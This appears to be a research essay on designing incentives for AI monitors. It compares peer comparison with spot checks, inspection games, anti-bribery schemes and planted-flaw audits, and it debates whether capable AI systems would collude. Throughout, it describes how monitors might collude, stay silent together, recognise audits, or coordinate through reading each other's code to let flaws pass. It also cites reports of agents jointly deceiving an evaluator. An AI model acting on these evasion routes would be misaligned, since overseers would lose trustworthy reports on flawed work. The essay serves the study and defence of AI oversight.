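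Peer comparison can help keep an honest group honest, an advantage the theorem leaves out because it concerns moving a group out of a bad equilibrium. Mutual honesty is an equilibrium under peer comparison, so a group that is already honest has a reason to stay honest even without spot checks. Under flat payments, the incentive to be honest disappears once the share of spot checks drops below 25%.

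Even a very small share of spot checks also makes it unattractive for monitors to collude by swapping the labels "fine" and "flawed". Kong and Schoenebeck proved in 2016 that no rule based on reports alone can guarantee a strictly higher reward for honesty than for swapping. With any positive share of spot checks, the honest group gets a higher reward, because monitors that swap labels match the truth only 10% of the time. However, swapping remains an equilibrium while the share is small.

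De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a tree of student graders that keeps honesty the only equilibrium with very few checks. The theorem does not cover this scheme either, because Gao and colleagues compare schemes in which everyone faces the same chance of a check. They point out that the tree treats students differently and requires each student to know which layer they are in.

### Payments across several tasks

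In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh tried to solve the problem without trusted reports by using the rule that subtracts chance agreement. They designed it for workers who must put in effort before they have a verdict to report. They proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays workers more.

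They also proved a result that supports the first view. If there is any chance, however small, that a worker's partner is a trusted one who always reports honestly and is right more than half the time, then all workers making no effort is no longer an equilibrium. This holds even if nobody knows who the trusted workers are. In such a group, every report earns zero unless the partner is trusted, so an honest worker gains when matched with a trusted partner and loses nothing otherwise.

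An honest monitor does lose the cost of its effort, and the proof offsets this by raising all the rewards. In the worked example, an honest monitor earns 0.27 with a component as its partner and zero with a silent partner. At the original rewards, components must make up at least 19% of partners to cover the effort cost of 0.05. If they make up 10%, the overseer has to nearly double the rewards, and if they make up 1%, the rewards must rise about nineteenfold. The share can therefore be as small as the overseer likes, provided that the rewards grow in inverse proportion to it.

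Dasgupta and Ghosh thought that random checks against known answers would waste too much effort at the scale required, though they did not give the formal argument. Their own guarantee assumes that tasks look alike until a worker examines them, so a worker who makes no effort can only guess at random. Reference numbers break this assumption because they let monitors tell tasks apart without examining them. Monitors that report "flawed" for odd numbers earn 0.50 per task under the rule. Even if examining were free, 65% of partners would have to be honest before one of these monitors gained by abandoning the scheme.

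Adding spot checks that subtract chance agreement in the same way tests Gao and colleagues' theorem directly. The honest group earns more than the group that uses reference numbers once the overseer checks 50% of tasks, and a lone monitor gains by leaving the reference-number group once the overseer checks 66%. If unchecked tasks pay a flat amount, checking 15% is enough.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

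Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accepted the objection about low-effort signals and looked for a payment rule that overcomes it. In their main example, ten people judge an essay. Those who judge its quality are right 70% of the time, those who judge its writing style are right 90% of the time, and everyone can see its length. Two judges of quality therefore agree on 58% of essays, two judges of style on 82%, and two judges of length on all of them, so a rule that pays for agreement pays most for reporting length, the least useful answer.

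Their remedy relies on experts knowing what non-experts would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa. Someone who knows the answer is Maine can usually predict that guess, but someone who guesses Florida can't predict Maine. The scheme asks participants for their own answer and, if they wish, the answers that less careful people would give, and pays more for information that takes more expertise. A careful essay grader could report both that the essay is well written and that its argument fails, and would earn more for the second report.

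Under this scheme, monitors would report their superficial impression of a code change alongside their verdict on it. The difficulty is specifying which signals take little effort to obtain. One version needs only a few tasks but requires the hierarchy of signals beforehand, while another infers the hierarchy from the reports and needs many tasks. An overseer could list length and formatting in advance, but capable monitors might coordinate on a feature missing from the list. Uninformative equilibria also remain, because the scheme still compares reports only with other reports. Spot checks need no such list, because any useless signal matches the truth no better than chance.

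### Measuring peer comparison in spot checks

Zhang and Schoenebeck, in *High-Effort Crowds* (2023), found a result that seems to contradict the second view. In their simulations, once participants were working reasonably hard, peer comparison was about as sensitive to a participant's effort as checking a random 20% of tasks against the truth. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), tried to explain the conflict and turned the comparison into a general measure. A payment rule's spot check equivalence is the share of tasks that an ideal checker, who knows the true answers, would have to check to motivate participants equally well. A value of 1 is as good as checking every task, and 0 is as good as paying at random.

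They judged how well a rule motivates people by calculating the total payment needed to keep everyone at a given level of effort. Two proxies are easier to calculate. One is the correlation between a participant's score and the quality of their reports. The other is how much a participant's average score changes with their effort, relative to the random variation in the score. Xu and colleagues proved that the two proxies are equivalent when scores and quality follow bell curves and the group is very large.

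The main simulation had 50 workers and 500 tasks, with five workers on each task and error rates taken from a Mechanical Turk dataset. Workers earned money according to how many others they outscored. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, rewarding workers simply for matching their partners' reports did better than checking 60% of tasks. Rules that correct for chance agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort, peer comparison did much worse, because a worker's score then depends on partners whose reports are mostly noise.

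Plain matching did surprisingly well for the rule under which silence earns the most. This is because the simulated workers always report what they observe and cannot switch to silence, and the equilibrium only requires that none of them gain from a small change in effort. The measure therefore shows how well peer comparison motivates a group that is already honest. In the worked example, peer comparison gives honesty an advantage of 0.16 per task when the partner is honest, as much as checking 80% of tasks would. When the partner is silent, it gives honesty a disadvantage of 0.34, and the equivalent share of checked tasks would be below zero.

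Xu and colleagues also criticise the theorem itself. Gao and colleagues assume that workers who make no effort all see the same signal, and that agreeing on it pays more than honesty even for workers who do not mind the effort. Under these assumptions every peer comparison rule has a spot check equivalence of zero, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Xu and colleagues still accept that the criticism of peer comparison may be strong in practice, because signals that take little effort to see are common. For example, people who label AI answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

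Another of their objections, which matters more for the threshold share, is that Gao and colleagues hold the reward for passing a spot check fixed, but the overseer can raise it. In the worked example, doubling the reward halves the threshold from 25% to 12.5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 2.5%. A company has to find the money to reward human workers and usually cannot fine them, whereas an overseer who trains AI monitors can set the reward at any level. The 25% threshold therefore depends on the rewards the overseer chooses.

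The two schemes rank in the same order after the change. With a tenfold reward for spot checks and the original peer comparison on other tasks, the honest group earns more than the silent one once 11% of tasks are checked, and a lone monitor gains by leaving the silent group once 17% are checked. Both thresholds are well above 2.5%. Large rewards on rare checks make training noisier, since a monitor would learn about its accuracy from only one task in forty, so the number of checks matters as well as their share.

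### Peer prediction for language models

The best evidence that peer comparison can work on AI systems comes from Qiu and colleagues' scoring scheme. Participants take turns as the source, whose answer is scored, and the target, whose answer an expert model tries to predict. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer, and the source's score is the increase in log probability.

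In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The researchers instructed one copy to deceive. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They computed the scores without using the correct answers, but training on them restored more of the lost accuracy than training on quality ratings from a judge about fifty times the size of the expert.

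The expert counts as a non-strategic component because nobody trained it on the scores. But it makes predictions rather than giving verdicts, so its reports are not spot checks. The result shows that an overseer can sometimes get useful training rewards from peer comparison without any trusted reports, which is more than one would expect under the second view.

The reliability of the scores varied greatly with the expert's size and the subject. In a separate test, their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert cannot solve the question itself, so it relies on the source and a misleading answer is penalized. Across topics in mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy,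 but for general knowledge the correlation was −0.56.

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward when all the models share the same prior beliefs. In the proof, however, each participant has a single private answer, which it can report truthfully or distort. The proof assumes that participants have no second, easier signal to report instead, an assumption Gao and colleagues had challenged ten years earlier. The theorem would not cover a group of models that based their answers on some irrelevant feature of each question.

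Their test of group deception is more encouraging than the theorem's limits suggest. Using an expert of 360 million parameters, the researchers compared each participant's score with what it would have scored had it alone switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall whether one, two or three of the four participants were deceiving. In the terms of the worked example, a lone participant gained by leaving the deceivers, even without spot checks. With a larger expert, however, the scores favoured deceivers once they made up half of the group. Training several models together on these scores would also be a harder test than instructing some of them to deceive.

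### When the auditor cannot commit to a rate

The thresholds for spot checks assume that the overseer decides in advance what share to check and keeps to it. Audits cost money, and once monitors are honest most audits find nothing, so an overseer will be tempted to cut them. Economists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check, the other side decides whether to comply, and neither can commit to a choice beforehand.

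Suppose that an audit costs the overseer 1, reveals the truth, and prevents a loss of 10 if the monitor has missed a flaw. The overseer picks tasks to audit without looking at the reports, false alarms cost nothing, and monitors earn a flat amount on tasks without an audit. An honest monitor misses a flaw on 3% of tasks, so an audit saves 0.30 on average, which is less than it costs. If the overseer stops auditing, monitors do better by staying silent. They then miss the flaws in 30% of tasks, so an audit saves 3 on average and the overseer wants to audit every task. Once it does, monitors do better by reporting honestly, and audits again save less than they cost.

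In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. A monitor is indifferent when the accuracy reward from effort equals its cost, or 0.20*a* = 0.05, where *a* is the audit rate. The audit rate is therefore 25%, as in the earlier formula. Let *s* be the share of tasks on which the monitor stays silent. The overseer is indifferent when the expected saving from an audit equals its cost:

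10 × [0.03(1 − *s*) + 0.30*s*] = 1.

This gives *s* = 0.07/0.27, so the monitor skips about 26% of its work. The overseer audits just enough to make the monitor's expected payoff the same whether it works or skips.

If the overseer is free to adjust the audit rate, raising the monitor's reward for accuracy leads to fewer audits but not better reports. Doubling the reward halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the silence rate at 26%. Halving the cost of an audit leaves the audit rate at 25% but reduces the silence rate to about 7%.

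The overseer does much better if it can commit to an audit rate. Without commitment, it loses an average of 1 per task to audits and missed flaws combined, the same as if it audited every task and ignored the monitors. If it could commit to a rate just above 25%, the monitors would be honest and its average loss would be about 0.48.

A company that runs AI monitors may find it easier to commit to audits than a human inspector would. It can set aside the audit budget before training starts and have a program randomly choose which tasks to audit. Training also responds to the audits that take place, so a monitor that is no longer being trained will not gradually stop reporting merely because audits become rarer, unless it pursues goals beyond its reward. If training continues, a monitor can learn from a lower audit rate just as it learned from the higher one.

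The overseer's commitment to reveal what the checks found can also matter. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) studies a firm that hires workers for jobs such as sorting images and monitors them by comparing their messages. The best contract monitors with an arbitrarily small probability if the firm can commit to revealing the other workers' messages truthfully, but it needs a definite amount of monitoring if the firm can hide messages.

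## The view that hidden differences between monitors matter more than their number

Peer comparison and spot checks both assume that each monitor chooses its report alone. Economists who study corruption worry instead that an inspector will sell a false report to the people being inspected. They treat the bribe as a trade, and trades often fail when the buyer does not know the seller's price. On this third view, an overseer may gain more from making monitors differ in hidden ways than from adding more of them.

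### Collusion as a side deal

Jean Tirole introduced the standard model of collusion in 1986. A principal hires an agent, who knows something about the work that the principal does not. A supervisor sees evidence of what the agent knows and reports to the principal, but the agent can offer to pay the supervisor to hide that evidence. As von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) recount in *Sweet Lemons*, Tirole found that the supervisor is still worth having, although collusion distorts production and costs the principal extra money. In AI oversight, the overseer is the principal, the AI system being checked is the agent, and the monitor is the supervisor.

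Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, studied a version in which the agent decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a factory, much like the polluters in a field trial in Gujarat, India, can gain 50 by dumping waste illegally. If an inspector reports the dumping, prosecution costs the factory 100. An inspector who hides the evidence has a 25% chance of being caught and losing the job, along with its premium, the amount it pays above other jobs.

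Without bribes, inspectors gain nothing by lying, so the regulator needs no premium. With bribes, an inspector paid a premium of 40 loses 10 on average by lying, and so will accept any bribe above 10. The factory gains 50 from dumping and keeps nearly 40 of it after paying the bribe. To deter dumping, the regulator has to raise the premium to 200, which raises the smallest acceptable bribe to 50, the factory's whole gain.

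This calculation assumes that the factory knows the premium. If it doesn't, it can offer a large bribe and overpay, or offer a small one and risk a refusal, which leads to prosecution. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, analysed collusion between parties who hide information from each other, and Ortner and Chassang built on it.

### Keeping the inspector's reward secret

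In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, the regulator commits to a set of premiums and to the share of inspectors who will get each. It then draws a premium for each inspector and tells only that inspector the amount. The factory decides whether to dump waste and, if it does, offers a bribe. The inspector accepts if the bribe exceeds the expected loss, which is a quarter of the premium, and otherwise reports the truth.

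Suppose half the inspectors have a premium of 200 and half have none. Those with no premium accept a tiny bribe, but the others report the factory, so prosecution costs it 50 on average. All the inspectors accept a bribe of just over 50. Either way the factory loses its whole gain, so it has no reason to dump. The average premium is 100, half of what the regulator needed when every inspector had the same premium.

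The regulator can save more by varying the premiums. Let *g* be the factory's gain, *k* the cost of prosecution and *q* the chance that the regulator discovers a false report. Ortner and Chassang proved that the cheapest scheme gives a premium of *w* or less to a share (*k* − *g*)/(*k* − *qw*) of inspectors, for every *w* up to *g*/*q*. With the factory's figures, half the inspectors still get nothing and the rest get various amounts up to 200. Any bribe up to 50 gives the factory the same payoff, on average, as obeying the law. A bribe of 20, for example, works on 62.5% of inspectors and saves the factory 80 each time it works. The average saving is 50, which equals the factory's loss from dumping without a bribe. The average premium falls to about 61.

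Each inspector has to know their own premium without the factory knowing it. If inspectors knew only the average premium, each would accept any bribe above about 15, and the factory would keep almost 35 of its gain. If the factory knew every premium, it could pay almost nothing to bribe the inspectors who have no premium.

To guard against bribery, a regulator can also secretly vary scrutiny among inspectors instead of pay. Ortner and Chassang think this may be more practical, because close scrutiny does not hurt an honest inspector. If all inspectors had a premium of 200, the regulator could leave half of them unchecked and reduce the average chance of discovery from 25% to about 8%.

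Inspectors who refuse every bribe do the same job as those with high premiums. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. In the factory example, if a share *h* of inspectors never take bribes and the rest have no premium, a tiny bribe fails with probability *h* and costs the factory 100*h* on average. The threshold share is the factory's gain divided by the cost of prosecution, which is 50%. If prosecution cost 1,000, it would be 5%.

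### When secret rewards make bribery easier

Many inspectors would feel bad about lying, and each knows their own reluctance better than the factory does. Ortner and Chassang found that adding a second secret, how much each inspector expects to lose from discovery, can then help the factory. Suppose reluctance, measured in money, runs from 0 to 100, and strong reluctance is more common than weak, with a share (*x*/100)² of inspectors below any level *x*. If every inspector has an expected loss of 20, a bribe of 60 works on those with a reluctance below 40, or 16% of them. If the regulator instead gives half the inspectors an expected loss of 0 and half a loss of 40, the same bribe works on 36% of the first half and 4% of the second, or 20% overall.

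When weak reluctance is more common, secret differences help the regulator. If the share below *x* is the square root of *x*/100, the same change reduces the bribe's success rate from 63% to 61%. Ortner and Chassang proved that, in general, a fixed reward is best if the share curve bends upwards all the way to the cost of prosecution, and a random one is best if it bends downwards. Randomising helps whatever the curve if the factory's best bribe against a fixed reward is no more than half the cost of prosecution.

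An overseer of AI monitors is unlikely to know the shape of this curve. Counting reports before and after a change wouldn't show whether the change helped, since fewer reports of flaws could mean better work or more collusion. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing inspectors who have different rewards under the same policy. If a small shift towards some reward levels would raise the number of reports with the agents' behaviour held fixed, then making that shift will reduce violations. An overseer could apply this test to secret differences in scrutiny without knowing which tasks actually had flaws. However, the test assumes that each monitor responds only to its own incentives.

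### A market for bribes that collapses

Von Negenborn and Pollrich went further and designed payments under which no bribe is worth offering. They compare the result to the market for used cars, where only sellers know which cars are bad. A buyer who offers an average price attracts the owners of bad cars and puts off the owners of good ones. Buyers then offer less, which puts off still more owners of good cars.

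In a version of their example, an agent and a supervisor both know whether a piece of work is fine or flawed. Each reports a verdict, and both lose 100 if the verdicts differ. The agent gains 10 if they agree on the wrong verdict. Before they report, the overseer tosses a coin and shows the result only to the supervisor. The coin decides the payments, and if the work is in fact flawed the outcomes are these:

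| | Both report "flawed" | Both report "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: agent | 11 | −1 |
| Heads: supervisor | −5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tails: agent | −11 | 21 |
| Tails: supervisor | 5.5 | −5.5 |

If the coin lands heads, the supervisor gains 11 from a false report and the agent loses 12. If it lands tails, the supervisor loses 11 and the agent gains 32. A bribe below 11 therefore attracts the supervisor only after heads, when the agent loses from a false report. A bribe above 11 attracts the supervisor after either result, but it exceeds the agent's average gain of 10. If the agent could see the coin, the two would strike a deal after every tails.

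The supervisor's payments average zero, so truthful reports cost the overseer nothing extra. No fixed payments could achieve this, because two parties with no secrets from each other would choose whichever report gave them the larger total. The total would have to be 10 higher for "fine" when the work is fine and 10 higher for "flawed" when it is flawed, which is impossible with fixed payments.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich proved that secret payments can achieve any outcome that an overseer could achieve if the supervisor's evidence were public. Unlike Ortner and Chassang's result, theirs does not depend on what the supervisor was already hiding, but it requires that side payments cannot depend on the payments the overseer makes later. It may also require very large penalties, because the agent's penalty has to grow without limit as the secret bonus becomes rarer.

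However, the mechanism compares two reports and punishes disagreement, so it has the same weakness as peer comparison. If either the supervisor or the agent always reports "fine", the other does best to report "fine" too. The supervisor then earns zero on average, the same as under honest reporting, and the agent gains 10 on every flawed task, without any bribe. Von Negenborn and Pollrich acknowledge that other equilibria, including collusive ones, may exist. They prove that no side deal can draw an honest pair into collusion, but they don't prove that a pair already reporting dishonestly will switch to honest reports.

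### An honest auditor behind one who can be bought

An overseer may also have a few honest checkers who cost too much to use every time. Kofman and Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) considers shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are honest but expensive. The best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random. Punishing the manager more harshly instead would make collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager with more to lose will offer the internal auditor a larger bribe.

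Auditing more often can cause a similar problem if the auditor can be bribed. Bizzotto and De Chiara (2022), in *Frequent audits and honest audits*, studied a regulator who wants audits both to detect violations and to encourage firms to invest in compliance. More frequent audits require larger payments to keep the auditor honest, so a regulator on a fixed budget may have to trade frequency against honesty. A larger budget does not always lead to more frequent audits, and tolerating some collusion can encourage firms to invest.

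The value of frequent audits also depends on whether auditors can invent evidence. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that frequency makes no difference if the auditor is honest, or if a colluding auditor can hide evidence but not forge it. An AI monitor that gives only a verdict can report anything. Requiring it to support each "flawed" verdict with a test that the code fails would make inventing a flaw harder, though the monitor could still hide one.

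All these contracts depend on the principal carrying out the audits it has promised. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless without such a commitment, however harsh the penalties for fraud. They see this as a reason to hire independent external auditors.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, asked whether two inspectors who both take bribes can police each other when no honest auditor is available. Suppose a firm keeps 100 if nobody reports it. When the first inspector reports nothing wrong, the regulator sends a second inspector half the time. An inspector who exposes the other's false report earns 90, and the one who lied suffers a punishment worth 220.

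If the inspectors never know who is first and who is second, the firm can buy off both with equal bribes between 30 and 67. Raising the punishment does not help, because no one exposes the bribery when both inspectors accept. If they always know their positions, the firm can pay the second inspector 90 and the first almost nothing.

The solution is for the regulator to tell the second inspector their position only some of the time, and to keep this secret from the firm. An inspector who knows they are second also knows that the first took a bribe, and can earn 90 by reporting it. If the regulator tells the second inspector half the time, the first faces a real risk of punishment. The smallest bribe that an uninformed inspector will accept rises to 62, while the most the firm can afford falls to 60, so they cannot agree on a bribe. The informed inspector, though entirely self-interested, has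 the same effect as a non-strategic component.

The result holds only if the inspectors cannot talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée warn that collusion becomes more likely if the game repeats, as it would for monitors that train together. Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) examines another problem with mixing honest and dishonest auditors. A principal who can't tell them apart has to reward both kinds for refusing bribes, so preventing collusion can cost more than allowing some of it.

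### Paying monitors to find planted flaws

An inspector can also fail by not looking, even if nobody offers a bribe. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that gives a monitor reason to look when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor sees. The principal occasionally asks the agent in secret to break the rules, then pays the monitor for reporting the violation. The principal knows when it made the request, so it can check the monitor's report. The principal must accept, though, that the agent will behave correctly almost always instead of always, which economists call virtual enforcement.

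For AI monitors, the overseer could secretly prepare some tasks, half with a planted flaw and half known to be sound. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on these tasks and a flat reward on all others. With the accuracy and effort cost of the earlier worked example, an honest monitor earns 0.90 on average on a prepared task, while one that does not examine the task earns 0.50 on average whatever it reports. The threshold share of prepared tasks is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, half the share that spot checks on ordinary tasks required. The overseer already has the answers, so nobody has to re-examine the prepared tasks, but someone has to create realistic flaws and remove them afterwards. The monitors must also be unable to recognise these tasks.

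An agent who receives a secret request can tell the monitor about it, and the monitor can then collect the reward without checking the work. Von Negenborn and Pollrich point out that Rahman's contract is vulnerable to collusion and suggest combining it with their own secret payments. If a separate program planted the flaws in finished work, the agent would have nothing to reveal.

### Monitors that share weights and cannot take money

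The overseer's secrets are harder to keep when the agent and the monitor are copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they tend to respond alike to the same input. An agent could estimate what a monitor would accept by considering what it would accept itself. Human experts often have connections with the people they assess, as Mookherjee (2020) notes of credit rating agencies and borrowers, but they are not copies of those people. To keep monitors different, the overseer would have to train them separately or give them private instructions that change their behavior.

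In the factory example, a leak would shrink the regulator's saving over a fixed premium from 50% to 20%. Suppose half the inspectors have a premium of 200, half have none, and the factory can guess which kind it faces with 80% accuracy. If it offers a tiny bribe whenever it guesses that the inspector has no premium, the bribe fails only 20% of the time, so dumping is profitable. To stop this, the regulator would have to give the premium to 80% of inspectors.

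An AI system cannot bribe another by handing over its training reward, but two systems that take turns as agent and monitor could trade favours by approving each other's work. This requires each to recognise the other later, so an overseer could disrupt it by hiding identities and changing partners. A monitor that shares the agent's goals is harder to deal with, because it needs nothing in return. Ortner and Chassang assume that an inspector never benefits from lying, apart from any bribe. If hiding the evidence were itself worth 20 to the inspector, the fixed premium that deters dumping would rise from 200 to 280.

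In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) group human measures against collusion into five families, including sanctions and auditing, and propose AI versions of each. They recommend random audits in addition to those triggered by suspicious behaviour, because AI agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. They also expect random audits to make stable collusion harder, citing one study. Their survey is mainly conceptual and includes no experiments of its own, so it provides no independent evidence that random audits work on AI agents, or of how many an overseer would need.

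Some of the survey's other proposals are closer to the third view. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the situation, so that none can easily check whether the others are keeping to an arrangement. They also recommend mixing models from different developers, since copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same behaviour without communicating. They warn that AI agents may collude without internally representing that they are doing so. Such agents could not respond to a reward for confessing.

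### Groups that never bargain

In the worked example, each silent monitor stays silent because its partners do. The monitors need no side deal, so making bribes harder to arrange would not change their reports. Treating monitors unequally can still help. An overseer that mixes spot checks with peer comparison has to check 72% of reports to break up a silent group if it checks every monitor equally often.

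In a large group, the overseer could instead check only a few monitors at just over that rate. Once those monitors become honest, the others sometimes have an honest partner, so a lower rate is enough to persuade the next monitor. When half the group is honest, the required rate is 48%, and when 78% is honest, the rest need no checks. Averaged over the whole group, the overseer checks about 40% of reports. The same rates would break up a group that reports "flawed" for odd reference numbers.

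This saving requires unequal rates, but they need not be secret. It also depends on monitors responding to the honest partners they meet. If unchecked reports earn flat pay, the threshold share is 25% whatever the partners do, so unequal rates would only mean that the monitors with fewer checks stay silent.

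## The view that capable AI systems will coordinate anyway

The 25% threshold for spot checks with flat pay holds only if monitors want nothing beyond their pay. Sceptics think very capable AI systems will have goals of their own and find ways to trust each other. Monitors could then agree to let a flaw through even when the overseer pays each of them to report it.

### Paperclips, staples and a promise

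The best-known statement of this view is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI systems far more capable than people will kill everyone. He argues that playing such systems off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what it probably contains. He writes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent".

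In his example, one system designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through, without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving the design, even though an overseer might expect their conflicting goals to make it expose the designer. People cannot join the deal because they cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems.

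The promise is a bribe far larger than any reward an overseer could offer. Keeping the checker's reward secret, as Ortner and Chassang's regulator does with inspectors, would not deter the designer. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* goes further and calls code inspection plausible but unnecessary, because AI systems with different goals would have enough reason to ally without it.

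### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that overseers can prevent collusion by design. He says collusion is hardest among many different systems with few channels for communicating or observing each other's actions, when each decision stands alone and a single defector ruins the plan. In his view, creating these conditions is also good engineering. Diverse critics catch more errors, for example, and fixed models with no memory of earlier tasks give stable results.

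Diversity among monitors can make collusion much less likely. Suppose that each of 20 monitors has a 10% chance of refusing to collude, and that one refusal is enough to expose a flaw. All 20 collude only 12% of the time if their refusals are independent, but 90% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

The overseer also has to believe the one monitor that refuses to collude. In the worked example, honest monitors each wrongly flag 10% of sound work. If 20 of them examined the same sound task, at least one would flag it 88% of the time. An overseer who acted on every lone flag would therefore reject most sound work, so a dissenting monitor needs to supply evidence.

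When Drexler posted his argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that 20 systems much smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, and that it was hubris to think people could stop them. Each system could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate and join in if the estimate was high enough. Different goals would not prevent this, because two systems can gain from a deal unless their goals are almost exactly opposed.

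Drexler answered that this did not address his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that people might get weaker AI systems not to cooperate, but doubted that those systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thought they could, by helping people to design and test defences.

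Another reader objected that copies of a model have no reason to betray each other, and that nobody knows how to make a model treat its copy as a stranger. Drexler agreed that an overseer must sometimes count copies as a single source of information. He suggested limiting what copies can tell each other, and rerunning them from saved states to probe for deception. A different reader found Drexler convincing about large groups but sided with Yudkowsky about unrestricted contests between two systems.

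### Programs that read each other

Game theory has a precise version of the idea of cooperating through code. Suppose two monitors find the same flaw and both want it to pass. If both keep quiet, each gains 2. If one reports the flaw alone, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both report it, each gets 0. In this prisoners' dilemma, each monitor does better by reporting the flaw, whatever the other does, so both report it, which is what the overseer wants.

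*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A monitor could submit a program that keeps quiet if the other program is identical to it and otherwise reports the flaw. If both monitors submit this program, both keep quiet and gain 2. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program reports the flaw, and the monitor that deviated gets at most 0. Keeping quiet is therefore an equilibrium, even though the monitors meet only once.

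Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. Reading code therefore adds equilibria but does not determine which one the players reach. It adds little under peer comparison, where silence is already an equilibrium. It is a greater danger to schemes that set monitors against each other, such as Kofman and Lawarrée's reward for an inspector who exposes a colleague.

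Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of Tennenholtz's program fail to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it. If the small probability is 5%, this chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright and each earlier program copies that choice. Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will.

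In practice, programs have had difficulty using each other's code, but language models are much better at reading code. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), programs received their opponents' source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. The strongest language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about game-playing code, and models also wrote programs that adapted to an opponent's program.

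Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. A language model read both players' strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money or keep it. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with players who would share in return came first, and the one that always kept the money came last. These strategies were binding because the language model acted on them. But a real monitor's account of its intentions would not bind it, and its weights are much harder to read than a page of English.

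### Monitors that see each other only in part

Real monitors would probably have only partial information about each other, such as past behaviour or the fact that they come from the same company. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, each program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, and a designer controls how much those probabilities reveal.

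Their main theorem on partial information concerns undetectable deviations, in which a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If both players can do this and neither program randomises, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the example with the flaw, both monitors go back to reporting it. Hiding information this way protects an overseer when the original game rewards reporting, but it does not remove silence under peer comparison.

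Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, with the same payoffs as in the example. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal removes. Each program had a caution level and cooperated if it assigned at least that probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 when signals reflected behaviour, and 0.07 when they reflected code similarity. At a caution level of 0.8, the threshold for behavioural signals was 0.48. At a caution level of 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

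At or above each threshold, every simulated population moved to full cooperation, which for an overseer means full collusion. Incautious monitors would therefore need to know very little about each other to collude. But the researchers set the caution levels themselves, and the results depend on which programs they chose. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. If they assumed the wrong answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

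The caution rule is close to the one Yudkowsky described in his reply to Drexler, and it suggests how non-strategic components might interfere with collusion. If a monitor has a caution level of 0.8 and has information only about the mix of its partners, it will stop colluding once more than 20% of them are honest. However, learning systems might adapt to an outsider and keep colluding around it, a possibility researchers have examined in pricing agents.

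Monitors could try to learn about each other through tests, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a monitor that can tell a test from a real case can behave differently in each. This ability helps the overseer if it means monitors cannot trust what they learn from testing each other, but harms the overseer when it lets them spot an audit. Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, even when doing so seemed to go against their individual interests.

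### Copies that choose as one

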